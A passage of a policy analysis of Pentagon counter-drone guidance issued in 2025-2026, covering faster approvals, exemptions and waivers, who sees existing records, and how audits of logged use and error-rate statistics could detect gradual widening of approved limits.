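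The permission thus widened to cover more targets and more places. The published accounts of the guidance don't mention autonomy, and they leave the judgement to commanders. But the directive on autonomous weapons lets a jammer choose which drones to jam without supervision or senior review. A commander who wanted to automate a jammer would have to turn "totality of circumstances" into software settings, and would have few fixed limits to copy.

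Hegseth's second order, dated 28 September 2026, concerned how quickly officials approve equipment. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

- Officials must treat delays as an operational risk, and are to use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- Anyone who denies a request to use counter-drone equipment must document the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.
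- If an official doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defence secretary's office.
- Once a system has had a weapons safety review, the services may not redo it for the same set-up and "use case" unless a material change has made the system riskier.
- Lawyers should generally finish a required review within ten days of receiving the information they need.

A corrected version followed on 5 November. It directs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections were administrative. They removed references to a deputy general counsel who would have helped coordinate a review before fielding, and routed completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

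Neither the Pentagon's release nor the published reporting on the two versions mentions a duty to log mistaken engagements. The September order left the existing rules on operational use in place, so commanders may have to report mistakes under those. The new orders create a central record of when officials refused or delayed, but apparently not of when crews jammed or shot down the wrong thing.

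### The Pentagon's reasons

The case for these orders starts with the rise in drone incursions over military installations. Breaking Defense reported that the military counted 230 between September 2023 and September 2024, and about 420 in roughly the same period a year later. Drones are cheap, and a hostile state or a smuggler can arm one or use it to study a base's defences. Vincent reported in November that Devin Kowalski of the FBI told reporters planners also have to consider a drone that does no harm itself but causes a panic or stampede at a large event.

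The old rules were also hard to follow. The December order replaced about ten memoranda that the Department of War called outdated and inadequate. A commander unsure which one applied could lose the minute or two in which a response was possible. The department wrote in its fact sheet that "We cannot wait for an incident," and it wanted commanders to hold drills and know beforehand that they could act.

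Removing the fence line also gives people more time to decide. If a drone is flying towards them at 15 metres a second, a crew that may act when it is 500 metres away has 33 seconds. At 2 kilometres, they have more than two minutes to look through a camera or call the nearest airport. A wider area can therefore improve supervision, but it also exposes more people, since a circle with four times the radius has 16 times the area, and much of the added land is outside the base.

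The reasons for faster approval are similar. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise to remove barriers "so our warfighters can take down drones". Getting authority to operate a system could take months even after testers had validated it. A second safety review of the same equipment in the same role takes time and yields little new information. Hegseth also made the task force the repository for hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that one base can use what another has learned.

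Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, called the equipment "the last resort or last line of defense" in an interview with CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point.

These are good reasons to end duplicate reviews and make officials explain refusals, but weaker reasons to record only one kind of mistake. Officials who approve weapons must weigh the harm prevented against the harm of wrong engagements, as a defender does. If their files list the danger of every refusal but not the damage from any approval, approvals seem harmless and almost any request seems worth granting.

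How far a safety review can be reused depends on whether the "use case" includes the location. If it does, a jammer cleared in the desert needs a new review before it goes to a base beside an airport. Otherwise, a new review depends on someone recognising the airport as a material change. The separate approval of radio frequencies should catch some of this danger, but the same order also called for ways to speed up that approval.

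### Who sees the existing records

American rules already create several records and duties that could reveal a gradual widening of the permitted categories, but most of them stay with the people who build, buy or use the weapon.

| Record or duty | Who is responsible | Who else is involved under the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding that a weapon is exempt (paragraph 2.2.b) | The weapon's programme office, under acquisition rules | The directive names no reader |
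| New review when targets, settings or algorithms change substantially (1.2.c) | The service that owns the weapon submits it | Three senior officials and their working group |
| Duty not to use a weapon beyond its exemption (2.12.c) | Combatant commanders | Senior officials, if the commander asks for approval |
| Legal review (2.9.c) | The military services and defence agencies | The general counsel, for weapons in senior review |
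| Waiver in an urgent case (4.2) | A senior official requests it | The deputy secretary |
| Data collected after fielding (2.5.c) | The programme office | The director of operational testing sets the standards |
| Delays and denials of counter-drone requests | The official who delays or refuses | The task force and, after 30 days, the secretary's office |

The written finding is the most useful of these for tracing how a category has widened, because it records the use officials intended. But the working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review only if a service or agency asks it to, and a programme office confident that its weapon is exempt has no reason to ask.

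Unlike the written finding, the duty on commanders covers actual use. But the directive doesn't require commanders to record whether each use met the terms of the exemption, and a commander who gradually put a supervised gun to new purposes could sincerely believe that every use was defensive.

Waivers became broader in 2023. The deputy secretary can now waive every requirement in the senior review, including the officials' check that lawyers have finished their work. The services must still separately review the legality of every weapon, so a lawyer should still see each one. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers.

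The directive also requires no report to Congress. Congress can demand one by law, and committees can ask for classified briefings, but lawmakers have to know what to ask for. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required senior review. In January 2023, when campaigners asked how the department had used the process, officials said they couldn't comment on specific weapons.

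The Pentagon's inspector general could be a suitable outside reader, because the office has a legal right of access to the people and documents it needs. In April 2026 it announced an evaluation of how the services were carrying out the task force's policy on testing, buying and employing counter-drone systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) shows that in June the office changed the objective to finding gaps in how well the systems work together. The notice gives no reason. The new objective no longer mentions employment, though it does address a real source of mistakes, since poor coordination led the military to bring down a border agency's drone.

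The task force would be a poor auditor of its own field. Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025) reproduces its founding memorandum, which places it under the deputy secretary and assigns it to deliver counter-drone equipment rapidly. Officials will review after 36 months whether it should continue. Because the task force has to show fast delivery to be continued, it has more reason to look for delays than for mistakes.

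In 2026, Hegseth also gave one manager precedence on acquiring unmanned systems over everyone except the secretary and the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* directs the under secretary for acquisition to support this manager. The same under secretary takes part in senior reviews before fielding and ensures that acquisition rules require the written findings of exemption. This official therefore has to both help the manager buy systems and check those purchases, though the conflict is limited because the manager has no authority over operational use.

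### Comparing approved limits with logged use

An adequate audit would start with the limits that officials approved, in numbers where possible, and compare them with what the weapon did. In a hypothetical case, an auditor could check three months of logs from a base's jammer against the limits approved for it.

| Approved limit | What 200 logged uses show | Kind of creep |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones only | 9 uses against signals that never matched a drone | Target |
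| Up to 2 kilometres from the fence | 31 uses beyond that distance | Place |
| Protecting the base | 4 uses at the request of the local police | Purpose |
| No more than 20 watts | 58 uses at 100 watts | Effect |
| An operator checks the camera first | 120 approvals in under two seconds | Supervision |

The auditor can find all of this without knowing whether any of the 200 uses was a mistake. Each of the 31 distant uses may have been sensible, and two seconds may be enough for an obvious case, but someone should still either raise the limit openly or enforce it. A single use outside an approved limit is enough to prompt that decision, whereas estimating an error rate can take thousands of uses.

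*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that write and run software, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each class. Restarting a service is often easy to reverse, so a good record of restarts doesn't justify letting the agent delete parts of a codebase. Similarly, a jammer's record over a base wouldn't justify letting it act alone over the neighbouring town. The work also mentions a proposal to widen authority once people approve about 95 per cent of an agent's suggestions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure.

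Approval rates can also hide the machine's mistakes. If an operator approves every engagement but first corrects the machine's choice of target in one case out of ten, the approval rate is 100 per cent, yet a machine acting alone would have been wrong a tenth of the time. The log therefore has to keep both the machine's original proposal and the operator's final decision. If operators change fewer and fewer proposals while mistakes increase, they have probably stopped checking.

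Weapons could also enforce some limits themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that armed forces register each autonomous system with the exact state of its software, and tie the weapons review to that state. An officer approves a mission plan, and the device rejects any manoeuvre outside it, even without a radio link. Its authority lapses at the plan's limits. Once back in contact, it sends records of its decisions, each tied to the limits in force at the time, to a central system for checking. The paper illustrates the proposal with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

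This design suits limits that a device can measure, such as area, time and software version. It would do less to enforce limits on purpose, because a device can't easily tell a defensive mission from an offensive one. It also might not have stopped the Patriot launcher that fired at a false track in 2003, because a false track can meet every limit that officers set for real missiles.

### How many engagements a clean record needs

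An auditor who also wants to know how often a weapon makes mistakes needs far more data. Suppose each engagement has the same independent probability e of being wrong. The chance of n engagements without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the auditor can rule out any e that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so

highest error rate that fits a clean record = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

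A record of 300 engagements without an error shows only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 engagements if none has an error, and more if any do.

| Wrong engagements on record | Engagements needed to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Engagements needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
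| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Few weapons accumulate this many engagements in peacetime. If crews had engaged a drone in every one of the roughly 420 incursions the military counted in a year, reaching 3,000 engagements would have taken about seven years. Engineers would have changed the software many times by then, and strictly speaking, each substantial change restarts the count.

Real records are also weaker evidence than the formula implies. Crews don't notice every mistake, because a jammed drone may drift away without anyone learning who owned it. If they notice only half, a clean record of 3,000 engagements shows only that the error rate is below 2 in 1,000. Engagements also come in clusters. If 3,000 drones arrived in 30 swarms, and the weapon tended to get a whole swarm right or wrong together, the record would be closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. Thirty clean tests are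 compatible with an error rate of almost 10 per cent.

The third reason is that an overall error rate mixes results from different places. Suppose a gun has 2,900 engagements at sea with no mistakes and 100 over a city with three mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1 in 1,000, but over the city it is 3 in 100. A programme office that reported only the overall rate would hide the kind of spread to new places that an audit should find.

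Simulation can supply large numbers of engagements cheaply, and the 2023 directive encourages it. It reveals only the failures its designers thought to include, so 3,000 simulated engagements can support a real record but can't replace one. Counting disasters is impractical when they are very rare. In the earlier example of a jammer near an airport, the limit was fewer than one airliner crash in 4,300 uses, and an auditor would need almost 13,000 uses without a crash to show that the jammer met it. It makes more sense to count warning signs, such as aircraft that lost their GPS signal while the jammer was on.

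### What should trigger a review

A review can begin automatically when mistakes reach a set number. Setting that number lower catches more problems but causes more needless reviews. For example, officials who accept an error rate of 1 per cent might count the mistakes in each batch of 100 engagements.

| Review begins after | Chance of a review if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a review if the true rate is 5% |
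|---|---|---|
| 1 mistake | 63% | 99% |
| 2 mistakes | 26% | 96% |
| 3 mistakes | 8% | 88% |
| 4 mistakes | 2% | 74% |

Three mistakes would be a reasonable threshold for reviewing a jammer whose errors cause hobbyists to lose their drones. A weapon that can kill should be reviewed after any wrong engagement that injures someone, even if its average performance is good. Officials should set these thresholds in advance, because after an accident the people responsible will find reasons to treat it as an exception.

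Even without a mistake, a new type of target, a use outside the approved area, a new software version or a long run of approvals each made in under two seconds could send the file to a reviewer. Most of these triggers resemble the changes that already require a new senior review of approved weapons. Applying them to exempt weapons too would close the gap that lets the Navy move the ship's gun into a harbour and use it against helicopters without any outsider seeing the change.

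The reviewer should be independent of both the unit that fires the weapon and the office that buys it. That rules out staff on loan to the new portfolio manager, because the manager may contribute to their performance evaluations. The inspector general could read the usage logs, but some harm from a jammer never appears in them. The November agreement on counter-drone equipment already involves the aviation regulator and the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees radio, as Vincent reported. Both are better placed than a base commander to hear about disrupted aircraft and radios.

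### Secrecy and delay

Militaries have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew that a gun would not fire at anything slower than 100 metres a second would fly slower, and one who knew that a jammer had a range of 2 kilometres would hover just beyond it. Even a count of engagements can reveal how much ammunition a ship has left.

The reasons for secrecy apply to the limits and the raw logs, which a reader with a security clearance could still check. They apply much less to yearly totals published after a delay, such as the number of exemptions granted, waivers issued, uses outside approved limits and confirmed wrong engagements. The Pentagon released a total of this kind in 2019, when it said that no weapon had required senior review, and doing so caused no obvious harm. The case for secrecy is also weaker at a base in Texas than at sea off Yemen, because jamming in Texas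 affects the government's own citizens.

Delay is a more serious objection to checking a weapon before it enters service. A base that waits six months for a jammer is unprotected during that time, and one drone with explosives could kill more people than years of mistaken jamming. But if 420 incursions a year were spread evenly over 100 bases, each base would average about a third of an incursion during a 30-day review, and most incursions are not attacks. Waiting therefore usually does little harm but occasionally does a great deal, which favours quick approval for bases with a known threat and ordinary reviews elsewhere.

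Reviewing logs afterwards causes no delay, so it fits the Pentagon's own aims well. The September order already encourages time-limited approvals. A commander could receive a jammer within days on a six-month approval, and renewal could depend on an outside reviewer finding that the crew had kept to the limits or had asked to change them.
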